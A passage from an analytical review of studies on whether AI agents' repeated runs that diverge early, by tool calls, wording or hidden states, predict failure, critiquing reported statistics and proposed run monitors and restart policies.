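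The rubric is lenient about arguments by comparison. For the email to Alice, it accepts any contact lookup whose name contains "alice" in upper or lower case, and any message that mentions 3pm. Most differences in wording therefore cannot cause a failure. This is often reasonable, because the simulated lookup also ignores case. But Yagubyan's conclusion that argument variance is "benign" applies to these tools and this rubric, and may not hold for others. In the Django example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs called the same tool with different arguments, and only one fixed the bug.

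The vague tasks would instead weaken the link between TSS and correctness. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, the rubric accepts any run that lists the calendar, whatever else it does, so varied runs can all pass. Yagubyan calls the rubric a proxy and proposes that human judges grade a random sample of 200 runs, which would show how much of the link remains.

The statistics also do not all fit 114 conditions. With that many, a correlation of 0.32 would have a p-value of about 0.0005, not the reported 0.005, and a correlation of 0.12 would have a p-value of about 0.20, not 0.31. Both reported p-values fit about 76 conditions, the number that four models would give. The tests that compare TSS with AC fit 125 conditions, the number Yagubyan also gives for the reliability check, but six models can supply only 114. The preprint explains neither the 76 nor the 125. The link to correctness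 probably holds either way, but if it was calculated from four models, it matters whether Llama is one of them.

One of the charts divides the conditions into thirds by TSS and gives 61%, 77% and 90% correct, but the text gives the same two outer values for halves. The chart and the text can both be right if correctness is flat within each half and jumps in the middle, but a labelling mistake seems more likely.

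### Conditions and single runs

The 90.2% and 61.2% figures describe groups of conditions. They indicate that a model tends to do better on tasks where its ten runs resemble one another. A monitor has to judge a single run, and these figures don't show whether the runs that deviate are the ones that fail.

*AI Agent Reproducibility* (Kelly, 2026), an article for the agent-monitoring company Waxell, applies the two percentages to single runs, giving 90.2% for those that stayed close to a reference and 61.2% for those that did not. But Yagubyan didn't compare runs with a reference in that analysis. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a paper on how reliably coding agents use stored instructions, is more careful and reports only that consistency was associated with correctness.

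Suppose an agent runs the Acme task ten times. In six runs it skips the contact lookup and fails the rubric, and in the other four it does the lookup and passes. Its TSS is 0.82 and its correctness is 40%, which fits Yagubyan's pattern of low consistency and low correctness. But the most common sequence is the wrong one, so a monitor that used it as the reference would flag the four correct runs and pass the six failures.

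Deviation can also appear to predict failure when it doesn't help the operator judge a particular run. For example, an easy task and a hard task might each have 1,000 runs, with 5% deviating and 10% failing on the easy task, and 50% deviating and 39% failing on the hard one. Within each task, deviating runs fail at the same rate as the others. But when the tasks are pooled, 36% of deviating runs fail, compared with 20% of the rest, because deviating runs are more likely to come from the hard task.

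Research on coding agents has found this problem with another signal, run length. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 19 coding agents. Across many tasks, a given agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. When different agents were compared on the same task, failed runs were shorter. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same concern about software that predicts failure during a run. Several such predictors have been evaluated on runs pooled from many tasks, so a good score may come from recognising hard tasks rather than runs that are going wrong.

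Yagubyan nevertheless states that a run whose tool sequence deviates from a reference is "nearly three times more likely to fail". The preprint doesn't show how this figure was calculated. The split between conditions implies failure rates of 38.8% and 9.8%, a ratio of almost four. Comparing odds instead gives 5.8, and comparing the middle third of conditions with the top third gives 2.3. Even a ratio of exactly three between conditions would not support the claim, which compares runs that deviate from the reference with runs that match it.

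A deviation can also be harmless. In *How GUI Agents Fail*, 51% of the 1,294 successful runs contained at least one deviation or loop. That study doesn't use a two-call reference, so the 51% isn't a false-alarm rate for the prefix check.

Low consistency is useful to an operator even if it only identifies difficult conditions. Ten trial runs of each type of task would show where a model is erratic, and the operator could then clarify those requests, use a different model or have a person review every result. The operator wouldn't need to monitor individual runs.

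A researcher could also use Yagubyan's data to test whether individual runs that diverge early fail more often. For each condition, they would find the most common pair of opening calls, flag the runs that begin differently, and compare the failure rates of flagged and unflagged runs. The runs already have scores, so this would need no new experiment. The preprint reports no such comparison, either for the first two calls or for the whole sequence.

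## Repeated runs of question-answering and coding agents

Mehta's question-answering study counts a run as correct if its answer matches the known one, whatever steps the agent took, whereas Yagubyan's rubric fails runs that skip an expected tool. Mehta's study covers 200 questions and four models, with ten runs of each model on each question, or 8,000 runs in all.

The questions come from HotpotQA and require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two contain the facts and eight are distractors. The agent has three tools: Search returns the titles of matching documents, Retrieve returns the text of one document, and Finish submits an answer. At a temperature of 0.7, runs averaged 4.2 to 5.4 steps, depending on the model.

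### How often runs differ by the second step

Mehta compared all ten runs of a question at once, whereas Yagubyan compared them in pairs. By step 2, runs had diverged on 50.5% of questions for Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The pooled figure for all four models is 18.8%, which implies about 15% for Gemini 3 Pro.

These are shares of all questions, while Yagubyan's 60% is a share of first divergences. To convert one into the other, we need the number of questions on which the runs diverged. The paper doesn't give that number, but it does give the number of questions on which ten runs produced three or more different action sequences, and the runs must have diverged on all of those.

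| Model | Diverged by step 2 | Three or more sequences | Highest possible share of diverging questions that diverged by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.5% | 69.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 15% | 39% | about 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4–6% | 22.5% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 4–6% | 29.5% | 20% |

The last column is the first figure divided by the second, using 6% for Claude and GPT-5. The true shares are probably lower, because runs that split into exactly two sequences also diverged. The calculation assumes that both counts use the same matching rule.

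For Claude and GPT-5, roughly three quarters or more of the diverging questions diverged after step 2. If the chance of diverging were small and the same at every step, the first two steps of a five-step run would account for about 40% of first divergences. These two models were therefore steadier at the start than later, which is the opposite of what a two-call check needs. Mehta's statement that divergence "concentrates at step 2" describes only Llama. Even Llama's opening steps may not be unusually variable, because a constant chance of diverging that was high enough to separate half the groups by step 2 would put a little over 60% of first divergences in those two steps.

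The available tools may partly explain this. An agent that can only search, retrieve and finish has little choice but to search first, and the obvious next step is to retrieve something it found.

### Two results that do not fit together

In Mehta's pairwise comparison, Llama's average agreement was 0.38 at step 1, 0.27 at step 2 and 0.13 at step 3. Claude's was 0.74 at step 2. These averages and the divergence percentages cannot come from the same matching rule.

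If a question's ten runs have not diverged by step 2, all 45 pairs of runs agree there and the question scores 1. If at most 6% of Claude's questions had diverged by then, its average would be at least 0.94, even if those questions all scored 0. The agreement averages come from only 100 questions, while the margins of error on the divergence percentages fit all 200. But even if all twelve diverging questions (6% of 200) were among those 100, the average would be at least 0.88.

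The most likely explanation is that the divergence percentages are based only on the kind of action, while the agreement averages also take arguments into account. A search query can be worded in many ways, so pairs of runs could easily disagree at step 1 even if all ten runs were searching. The paper defines the first divergence only as the earliest step where runs take different actions, without specifying whether the same kind of action with different arguments counts as different.

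The number of sequences supports the same conclusion. Llama's ten runs produced 4.2 different sequences on average. Ten runs split as evenly as possible among four sequences would agree in 8 of the 45 pairs of runs, or 18%, but Llama's agreement at step 3 was only 13%. The comparison is rough because the 4.2 average and the 13% cover different numbers of questions.

If this explanation is right, the matching rule matters a great deal even for a consistent model. If the rule compares only the kind of action, Claude's runs would differ within two steps on about one question in twenty. If it also compares arguments, about a quarter of all pairs of runs would differ at the second step alone.

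### Early differences and wrong answers

Llama answered correctly 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs diverged by step 2, and 85.8% of the time on the others. Treating early divergence as a warning would flag about 67% of Llama's wrong answers, but also 46% of its right ones.

A common way to score such a warning is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Llama's early-divergence warning comes to about 0.6.

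Mehta reports the AUROC for pairwise agreement at step 2, along with the best result for each model from measures that use complete runs:

| Model | Agreement at step 2 | Best measure over complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The step-2 results are close to chance. With 100 questions and about twenty failures, the standard error is around 0.07, so even Claude's 0.60 could easily be luck. Llama's 0.49 is lower than the 0.6 calculated above, perhaps because the agreement measure counts differences in query wording that have little to do with failure, or because the sets of questions differ.

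The two columns also differ in what they measure. For Llama, GPT-5 and Claude, the best measure was the entropy of the final answers, which is high when the ten runs give many different answers and doesn't depend on tool calls. The number of action sequences was the best measure only for Gemini. Mehta chose the best measure for each model using the same questions that produced the scores, which probably inflates the second column's scores a little. Still, complete runs clearly contain more information about failure than the second step does, except perhaps for Claude.

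Asking a model after each run how confident it was worked less well than measuring consistency. On a shared set of 100 questions, self-rated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55 for the three models Mehta tested, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency.

Like Yagubyan's figures for conditions, all these scores describe questions, not single runs, and they partly reflect which questions are hard. On questions with at most two action sequences, 82–87% of answers were correct, compared with 41–65% on questions with four or more. But when Mehta looked only at easy questions, the gap shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5, and vanished for Claude. This may overcorrect for difficulty, because the definition of an easy question depends partly on how often the model itself got it right.

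An operator who can complete several runs can use their answers directly. When three runs had to agree before the agent gave an answer, accuracy for Llama, Claude and GPT-5 rose by 6 to 14 points, to 87–88%, but the agent answered only 54–62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose by about one point. Taking a majority vote of three runs let the agent answer every question but raised accuracy by at most two points for any model.

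### Coding agents that use one tool

Many coding agents do nearly everything through a command shell, so their tool names contain almost no information. In *Consistency Amplifies*, Mehta (2026) ran three models five times each on ten bug fixes in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that uses the project's own tests to check whether a fix works. The agent could only write shell commands, so the tool name would be the same at every step.

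Mehta instead sorted the commands into categories, such as exploring directories, reading files, editing and testing. A task's first divergence was the first step where the commands from its five runs were not all in the same category.

| Model | Average steps per run | Average step of first divergence | Tasks diverged at step 1 | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.1 | 3.2 | 0% | 58% |
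| GPT-5 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 0% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.0 | 1.4 | 60% | 4% |

On these figures, a two-call check would miss the first divergence on at least half of the tasks for both Claude and GPT-5. A slightly longer prefix would do much better. By step 5, Claude's runs had diverged on 90% of tasks, with about forty steps still to go. Again, there is no sign that the first step is especially risky for these models. Under a constant hazard with the same average, there would be only a 2–3% chance that none of a model's ten tasks diverged at step 1.

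The figures are approximate, because they conflict with the paper's counts of opening commands. Two of Claude's 50 runs opened by reading a file, and the other 48 opened by exploring directories. At least one of Claude's tasks must therefore have diverged at step 1, but the reported share is 0%. Only one of Llama's runs opened by reading a file, so at most one of its ten tasks could have diverged at step 1, not the six reported.

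No two runs followed the same complete sequence of actions. An operator therefore couldn't choose the most common sequence as a reference, and would have to compare broader categories of actions or only the opening actions.

The first command did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones. GPT-5 always started by listing a directory, so a check of its first command would never have flagged a run, although 68% of its runs failed. Claude usually started with a file search. In 13 runs it listed a directory first, and 85% of those succeeded, compared with its average of 58%. A monitor that expected a file search would have flagged all 13. The higher success rate may only reflect which tasks Claude started this way, but most of the alarms would still have been false.

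Repeated runs of Claude first diverged from one another at about the same step as repeated runs of GPT-5, but the standard deviation of run length was 15% of the average for Claude and 32% for GPT-5. Mehta concludes that what happens after the first divergence matters too. In absolute terms, Claude's runs varied more, by about seven steps compared with about three for GPT-5. By either measure, the timing of the first divergence did not determine how much the runs varied afterwards, which counts against treating the first divergence as a measure of all the variation in a run.

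### From one token to a different patch

In a much larger study, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two agent programs, each at two temperature settings, ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The resulting 60,000 runs contained 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run, so the first two calls were about 6% of the calls in an average run.

They also compared the runs token by token. As with DeepSWE-preview, lowering the temperature delayed the first difference for Qwen3-32B on nano-agent. Its median moved from token 9 to token 32 when the temperature dropped from 0.6 to 0. The paper reports that runs differ within their first 1%, but this percentage probably counts the prompt, which is identical in every run. The paper equates DeepSWE-preview's median of token 5 with 0.5% of the run, which implies a run of a thousand tokens, and a run with about thirty tool calls is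 far longer.

At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's runs on nano-agent stayed identical for longer than at temperature 1.0, but its success rate was lower (20.4% versus 31.4%). Temperature may affect success in other ways, so this doesn't show that early variation helps, but it is a reason not to treat early variation as a fault in itself.

The Django example follows a small difference from the model's reasoning to the final patch. The task was to change Paginator, a class that divides a long list into pages, so that a Python loop could go through the pages directly. The two Qwen3-32B runs produced the same first 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

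The first run then searched only `django/core/paginator.py`, while the second searched `django/core/`. The first run had the right file but inserted the new method where it broke Python's syntax, and only the second run completed the task.

Comparing only tool names would miss this difference and any later one between two shell commands. A check that also compared arguments would detect it, but would flag the successful run if the failed one were the reference. It would also flag many harmless differences, because coding agents rarely write exactly the same command twice.

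Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the early difference in reasoning. That is plausible, but two runs can't establish it. The failed run found the correct file and made its fatal mistake later, when it placed the method. Qwen3-32B solved only about 16% of tasks in this setup, so a failed run needs no special explanation. A better test would restart the agent many times from each of the two opening calls and compare the success rates.

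### Similarity inside the model

Two runs with the same tool calls could still differ inside the model. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Mehta and Datta ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded the hidden state at the last token of every step.

They measured the similarity of two runs by the cosine of the angle between their hidden states, $\mathbf{h}_i$ and $\mathbf{h}_j$:

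$$\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{h}_j}{\|\mathbf{h}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_j\|}.$$

The value is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. Averaging over all pairs of runs gives one score per question at each step. Mehta and Datta then tested whether questions with similar hidden states also had runs of similar length.

At steps 1 and 2, similar hidden states did not predict similar lengths. The expected link became stronger at step 3 and peaked at step 4, with a correlation of −0.35, so runs with more similar states varied less in length. The researchers found this peak by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, but it remained significant after they corrected for the search. The link also appeared in two other models. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it peaked at step 3 with a stronger correlation of −0.83.

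Similarity in the retrieved documents is a simpler explanation for much of the HotpotQA result. Runs that retrieve the same documents have similar input, so they tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The similarity of the text returned by the tools in the first three steps had a correlation of −0.63 with variation in run length. Once Mehta and Datta accounted for that text, the hidden states no longer had a significant link to this variation.

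This is useful for designing a monitor because an operator can compare tool results without access to the model's internals. The overlap between search queries had a correlation of only −0.24, so the tool results were more informative than the queries. Comparing results would also treat searches for "Acme" and "Acme Corp" as the same whenever both return the same email.

Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that compares the hidden states of three runs at step 4, before the runs finish. It predicted variation in run length with an average AUROC of 0.81 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.94). But the test seems to have included only the most and least variable fifths of the questions, which are the easiest to tell apart. With ten runs per question, the same kind of measure scored 0.97 on those extremes and 0.73 on all the questions.

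Even a perfect version of this monitor would predict variability, not failure. The researchers compared questions that Llama nearly always got right with questions to which it usually gave the same wrong answer. Average similarity was 0.90 in one group and 0.93 in the other, which was not a significant difference. On hard questions, the hidden states did not even predict variation in run length.

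### What "early" refers to

"Early" refers to quite different points in these studies. Tokens can differ within the first few words, before the agent has called any tool. Llama's runs differ in the kind of action within two steps on half of the HotpotQA questions, but Claude's and GPT-5's usually do so later. The hidden-state result identifies the step at which similarity between runs best predicts how much their lengths will vary, which was step 3 or 4 for Llama, rather than the step at which runs first differ.

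A two-call check therefore comes after the first differences in wording, but before Llama's hidden states became informative about the rest of the run.

Sampling settings also affect how much the actions vary. In a small test by Mehta with 20 questions and five runs per question, Claude and Gemini averaged one distinct action sequence per question at temperature 0, while Llama still averaged 2.3. Gemini initially repeated the same sequence in more than 99% of runs even at temperature 0.7. It varied normally only after Mehta also changed top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens. An operator who records reference traces under one configuration and deploys the agent under another could get many more mismatches than expected, or almost none.

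### Failures that repeat

Mehta also counted how often an agent repeats the same mistake, which no comparison with its usual behaviour can catch. An agent is consistently wrong on a question if its ten runs produced at most two different action sequences and the majority answer was wrong.

| Model | Consistently wrong questions | Share of the model's wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 61% |
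| GPT-5 | 9% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 25% |

The problem is largest for Claude, the most consistent of the four. A more consistent agent causes fewer false alarms, but more of its failures look normal. The real percentages are probably somewhat lower, because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers over their wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

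In one of the astropy tasks, for example, the library silently converted a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future, and all five failed the tests. Comparing the runs with each other would have given no reason for concern.

Claude failed all five runs on three of the ten tasks, which accounts for 15 of its 21 failures. Mehta attributes all 15 to a wrong interpretation of the task, but also writes that on two of the three tasks the models had identified the right change and failed to implement it. The cause matters for improving the agent, but in either case the operator of a monitor that compares runs with one another has no successful run to use as a reference.

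The larger coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues allows a similar calculation. DeepSWE-preview, on an agent program called R2E-Gym, solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% at least once in five runs, and 15.5% in all five. The 47.1% of tasks that it never solved account for 72% of all failed runs. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent, which solved 63.5% of tasks in a single run, the share was 65%. Runs that failed on the same task may have failed in different ways, so they are not necessarily all consistently wrong in Mehta's sense. But no monitor could have separated good runs from bad ones on these tasks, because every run failed. Mehta and Datta found the same pattern in question answering, where only 13 of their 100 questions had both right and wrong runs.

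Making an agent more consistent doesn't necessarily help either. After step 3, Mehta and Datta inserted an instruction telling the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. The instruction reduced variation in run length by 28% compared with neutral text of the same length, and by 15% compared with the ordinary agent, though the 15% reduction was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% without it. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in general deployment because it could reinforce a mistaken reading of the task.

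## Benchmark logs: do failing runs go wrong early?

A test of whether an unusual opening predicts failure has to compare runs of the same model on the same task, so that differences in difficulty can't explain the result. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found such runs in the public logs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of realistic office and technical work with 604 tools in 32 applications. Each of 22 models attempted each of 108 tasks three times. A task takes about 20 tool-calling turns, compared with two or three calls in Yagubyan's experiment.

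### Comparing a model with itself

The logs contain all three runs for 2,286 pairings of a model with a task. The model succeeded every time in 12.5% of these pairings and failed every time in 65.0%. Lee studied the other 515 (22.5%), which had mixed outcomes. Neither the model nor the task can explain why one run succeeded and another failed within the same pairing.

Lee then measured how closely each run kept to the usual tools. A task's canonical tool set $C$ contains every tool that appears in more than half of the successful runs. For each model, Lee built the set only from other companies' or families' models, so that no run could help define its own standard. If $T$ is the set of tools that a run used, its adherence is

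$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|}.$$

Suppose the canonical set for the meeting task is search_emails, get_contact and create_calendar_event. Run A scores 1. Run C, which skipped the contact lookup, scores 2/3. A run that used all three tools and also listed the calendar would score 3/4. The order, number and arguments of the calls don't affect the score.

For 488 of the mixed pairings, other models had enough successful runs to define the set. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones (95% interval 0.043 to 0.077), which Lee translates into a 5.3 percentage point difference in the chance of success. The successful runs were more adherent in 59.8% of the pairings.

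Lee calls deviation a cause of failure because the paired runs differ only through random sampling. But that randomness also affects the agent's reasoning and the wording of its queries, and an agent may try unusual tools because it is already stuck. Lee acknowledges that another difference between runs could explain both the low adherence and the failure, and proposes an experiment that would steer drifting runs back to the canonical tools.

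### The start of the run

In 222 of the pairings, the three runs did not all start with the same tool. Lee found that 51.3% of the 308 runs whose first tool was in the minority succeeded. That rate is not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.69), and Lee's counts imply an average success rate of 49.4% for all runs in mixed pairings.

This is close to a direct test of a one-call prefix check, and the check would have been useless. If runs with an unusual first tool had failed three times as often as the others, roughly what Yagubyan claims for runs that deviate, only about 21% of them would have succeeded. A modest effect is still possible, since at the lower end of Lee's 95% interval, 45.6% of runs with an unusual first tool would succeed, compared with about 53% of the others. The test is also a little insensitive, because in at least 43 of the 222 pairings all three runs started with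 different tools, so there was no usual first tool.

Lee also measured the adherence gap between successful and failed runs at five points:

| Share of the run completed | Adherence gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | +0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | +0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | +0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | +0.039 | below 0.0001 |

Lee concludes that agents drift away gradually instead of taking one wrong turn early. The evidence against an early wrong turn is stronger than the evidence for gradual drift, because the gap barely changes between 25% and 75% of the run, although its p-value crosses 0.05, and about 60% of the final gap appears in the last quarter.

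One possible reason is that the canonical set can include the call that declares a task finished, as in one of Lee's examples. A run that stops before making this call loses points at the very end, whatever it did earlier. If the run and the canonical set together contain eight different tools, the missing call lowers the score by 1/8, and failed runs would have to omit it only 19 percentage points more often than successful runs to produce the whole increase in the last quarter. Repeating the analysis without the closing call would show how much of the increase remains.

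The timing of the first off-canonical call didn't predict success either, with a correlation of −0.020 (p = 0.61). Lee adds that runs which deviated early already had lower adherence before they deviated, and takes this as a sign of earlier drift. But their adherence may have been lower only because they had made fewer calls. Until its first off-canonical call, a run has used only canonical tools, so its adherence score is the share of the canonical set it has covered so far. A run that deviates at its third call has had only two calls to cover the set, compared with fourteen for a run that deviates at its fifteenth.

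### How much the null result shows

Ten percent of a 20-call run is two calls, so there are few tool names that could differ. In more than half of the mixed pairings, all three runs started with the same tool.

Even so, the result at 10% is fairly informative about tool names. Suppose the canonical set has six tools. A run that opens with two of them scores 2/6, and a run that opens with one of them and one other tool scores 1/7, a difference of 0.19. The upper end of the 95% interval for the gap at 10% is +0.009. In this example, failing runs would be at most about 5 percentage points more likely than passing runs to include an off-canonical tool in their first two calls. The result also fits Mehta's finding that agreement at step 2 barely predicts failure.

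The result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of early difference. Adherence ignores arguments, so it could not have separated the two Django runs. It also ignores order. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* finds that agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary their order, which a prefix check could detect but adherence could not. Lee also tried measures that account for order and got similar but weaker results. Finally, Lee left out 65% of pairings, including those in which a model starts a task the wrong way every time.

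Lee's figure for the gap over complete runs is 0.060 in the main analysis but 0.039 in the table above. They probably differ because the analysis by stage excludes runs with fewer than four calls and pairings with too few successful runs by other models at each stage. These exclusions reduce the sample from 488 pairings to 454. Lee doesn't give this explanation, and 488 still appears in one figure caption.

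The 34 missing pairings would account for the whole difference only if their average gap were 0.34, more than five times the overall average. An average that high is possible if many of these pairings contain a failed run that stopped after one or two calls and so used almost none of the canonical tools. Removing such runs from the remaining pairings would also shrink the gap. If this is what happened, the test of whether failing runs go wrong early excluded the runs that failed earliest.

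### Drift from one call to the next

Lee's other argument for gradual drift is based on 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls. A call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off-canonical if the previous call was too, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. Lee calls this self-reinforcing drift. The increase was 24.7 points in failed runs and 20.7 in successful ones.

But an effect of this size fades quickly. If each call depends only on the one before it, an off-canonical call raises the chance that the $k$th call after it is also off-canonical by $0.227^k$, which is 5.2 points for the second call and 1.2 points for the third. The average detour would last 1.7 calls. Off-canonical calls come in clusters, but this number alone doesn't show that one leads to more and more of them. Some clusters may be retries, since agents called the same tool again after about 47% of errors, whether or not the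 run went on to succeed.

Actual mistakes cluster more strongly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used labels that mark every step of a run as correct or incorrect. In software engineering tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. These percentages pool all runs, so the gap is partly due to some runs being error-prone throughout, whereas Lee compared calls within the same run.

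Both results support checking repeatedly rather than only at the start. In one of Lee's examples, an agent had to create a milestone on GitHub. The successful and failed runs used the same tools for their first five calls. At the sixth, the failed run fetched a web page in a different format, then made 32 more off-canonical calls without ever writing the required file. A check of the first two calls would have passed this run, but a running count of off-canonical calls would soon have flagged it.

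However, a repeated check can't treat every off-canonical call as a warning. At a baseline rate of 18.1% per call, about 98% of twenty-call runs would contain at least one, including most of the successful runs.

### Restarting the least adherent runs

Lee proposes a monitor that measures adherence when a run is 75% complete and restarts the third of runs with the lowest adherence. Lee estimates that restarting would raise these runs' success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%.

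Lee calculated this gain from the statistical link between adherence and success, without restarting any agents. The calculation assumes that a restarted run reaches the adherence of successful runs on the same task, but it may drift as well. Since the average run in mixed pairings succeeds 49.4% of the time, a plain restart might gain about 4.5 points, roughly half of Lee's estimate. This assumes that the flagged runs are spread evenly across easier and harder pairings.

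The 8.8-point gain also applies only to the restarted third. Averaged over all runs in mixed pairings, the gain is 2.9 points, and over the whole benchmark it is about 0.7 points if restarts don't help elsewhere. An operator usually won't know in advance which tasks have mixed outcomes. Adherence is lowest in pairings where the model always fails (0.525 on average, compared with 0.585 for failed runs in mixed pairings), so if a monitor covered every task, many of its restarts would go to the runs they are least likely to help.

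A live monitor also can't determine when a run is 75% complete, because the run's total length isn't known until it ends. In the GitHub example, the successful run took six steps and the failed one about 38. The 75% mark would come at the fourth or fifth step of the successful run and around the 28th of the failed one, after more than twenty off-canonical calls. An operator could check after a fixed number of calls instead, but Lee's estimate doesn't cover that.

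### Where annotators place the mistake

Several datasets from 2025 and 2026 record the step at which a failed run went wrong. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives a common definition, in which a step contains a decisive error if correcting it and continuing correctly from there would have turned the failure into a success. The critical step is the earliest such step.

Rahman and colleagues' dataset, Traverse, uses a slightly different target, the first mistake, defined as the earliest decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution. Two people marked it independently in each run, and a third settled disagreements. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) gives average positions for three other datasets, which contain failures by groups of cooperating agents.

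| Failed runs | Number | Position of the error | Run length | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traverse: software engineering | 306 | 14 | 23 | median |
| Traverse: terminal tasks | 541 | 7 | 24 | median |
| Traverse: biological data analysis | 38 | 2.5 | 9.5 | median |
| Who&When: algorithm-generated agent teams | 126 | 3.0 | 8.7 | mean |
| Who&When: hand-crafted agent team | 58 | 15.2 | 51.6 | mean |
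| TraceElephant: CaptainAgent | 85 | 6.0 | 20.5 | mean |
| TraceElephant: Magentic-One | 91 | 11.4 | 29.3 | mean |
| CORRECT-Error | 2,226 | 4.7 | 10.1 | mean |

Positions start at 0, so 3.0 means the fourth step. In the last five rows, a step is one agent's turn, which need not be a tool call.

In every row, the typical error comes after the second step. It comes earliest in biological data analysis, where half of the first mistakes fell within the first three steps, but that row has only 38 runs. These averages don't show how many errors fell within the first two steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives some evidence on the first step. It reports how often a fixed guess finds the labelled step. Guessing the first step was right for 16% of the algorithm-generated Who&When failures. For a set of failures on SWE-bench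 Verified, no fixed guess (first, middle or last step) was right more than about 5% of the time.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for and combine information, and found that the first errors in failed runs clustered near the start and end of the run. But 36.9% of successful runs also contained errors, so even a monitor that recognised every error would raise false alarms.

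The labels depend heavily on the rules behind them. Traverse doesn't count reading a file as a mistake, which rules out many opening calls. Naagarajan and Streif found average positions for the decisive step ranging from 37% of the way through a run to the last step. The late positions came from a customer-service benchmark in which many agents gave up, and the labelling rule assigned those failures to the point of giving up. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures from this benchmark, only 11.1% contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In those failures, the decisive step moved to the middle of the run.

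Who&When Pro is the largest of these datasets, with 12,326 failures, but it doesn't show where errors occur naturally. *ReCast* (2026) describes its failures as successful runs in which an error was inserted to make them fail, so the position of each error was set when the dataset was built.

Many failures may have no decisive step. In Rahman and colleagues' larger collection of 2,518 runs, about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point.

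### Locating the failure by restarting the agent

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, avoided labels by measuring how an agent's chance of success changed during a failed run. They restored the software environment as it was after step $t$, gave the agent the record of the run up to that point, and let it continue many times with fresh randomness. The share of successful continuations estimates

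$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t,\ B - t \text{ steps left}),$$

where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps and $B$ is the maximum number of steps. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in $V$.

They did this for failed runs of two Qwen models on SWE-bench Verified tasks that the model sometimes solved. The larger model had 47 such runs, which needed an average of 331 continuations each, and the smaller had 60. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run for the larger model and 27% for the smaller. Since the runs averaged 61 and 85 steps, that is roughly the 17th and 23rd step. This is early enough to save most of the run, but long after a two-call check has finished.

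The exact position of the decisive step is uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps rather than at one, and in simulated repetitions the method found the same decisive step only 28% of the time. Its advantage over labels is that it can detect an early choice that looks harmless but makes success less likely. At 64 of the 95 steps that AI judges had marked as the first mistake, the chance of success didn't drop. The same was true of 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had marked, so the positions in the table above may be less reliable than they look.

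The decisive step was usually an ordinary read. Reads made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps. In one run on matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, the agent's sixth step was a file search that led it to focus on the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from just before that search succeeded, compared with none of 32 from just after it. A monitor that compares tool names would have recorded the search as an ordinary shell command.

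This also changes how to interpret Lee's result. Failed runs can use almost the same tools as successful ones for the first half of a run even if they have already gone wrong, because the error is in what the agent searched for or how it understood what it found.

In 30 of the 47 failed runs, Shen and colleagues found a point, on average at step 7, where restarting looked at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. They also ran 240 actual restarts, limited to the number of steps remaining, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agents had continued. Some failing runs were therefore worth abandoning quite early, but finding those runs and the step at which to restart them took hundreds of continuations. Restarting at step 10 regardless of how the run was going would have lowered the expected success rate by 7 percentage points.

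## Where runs part in a deployed search assistant
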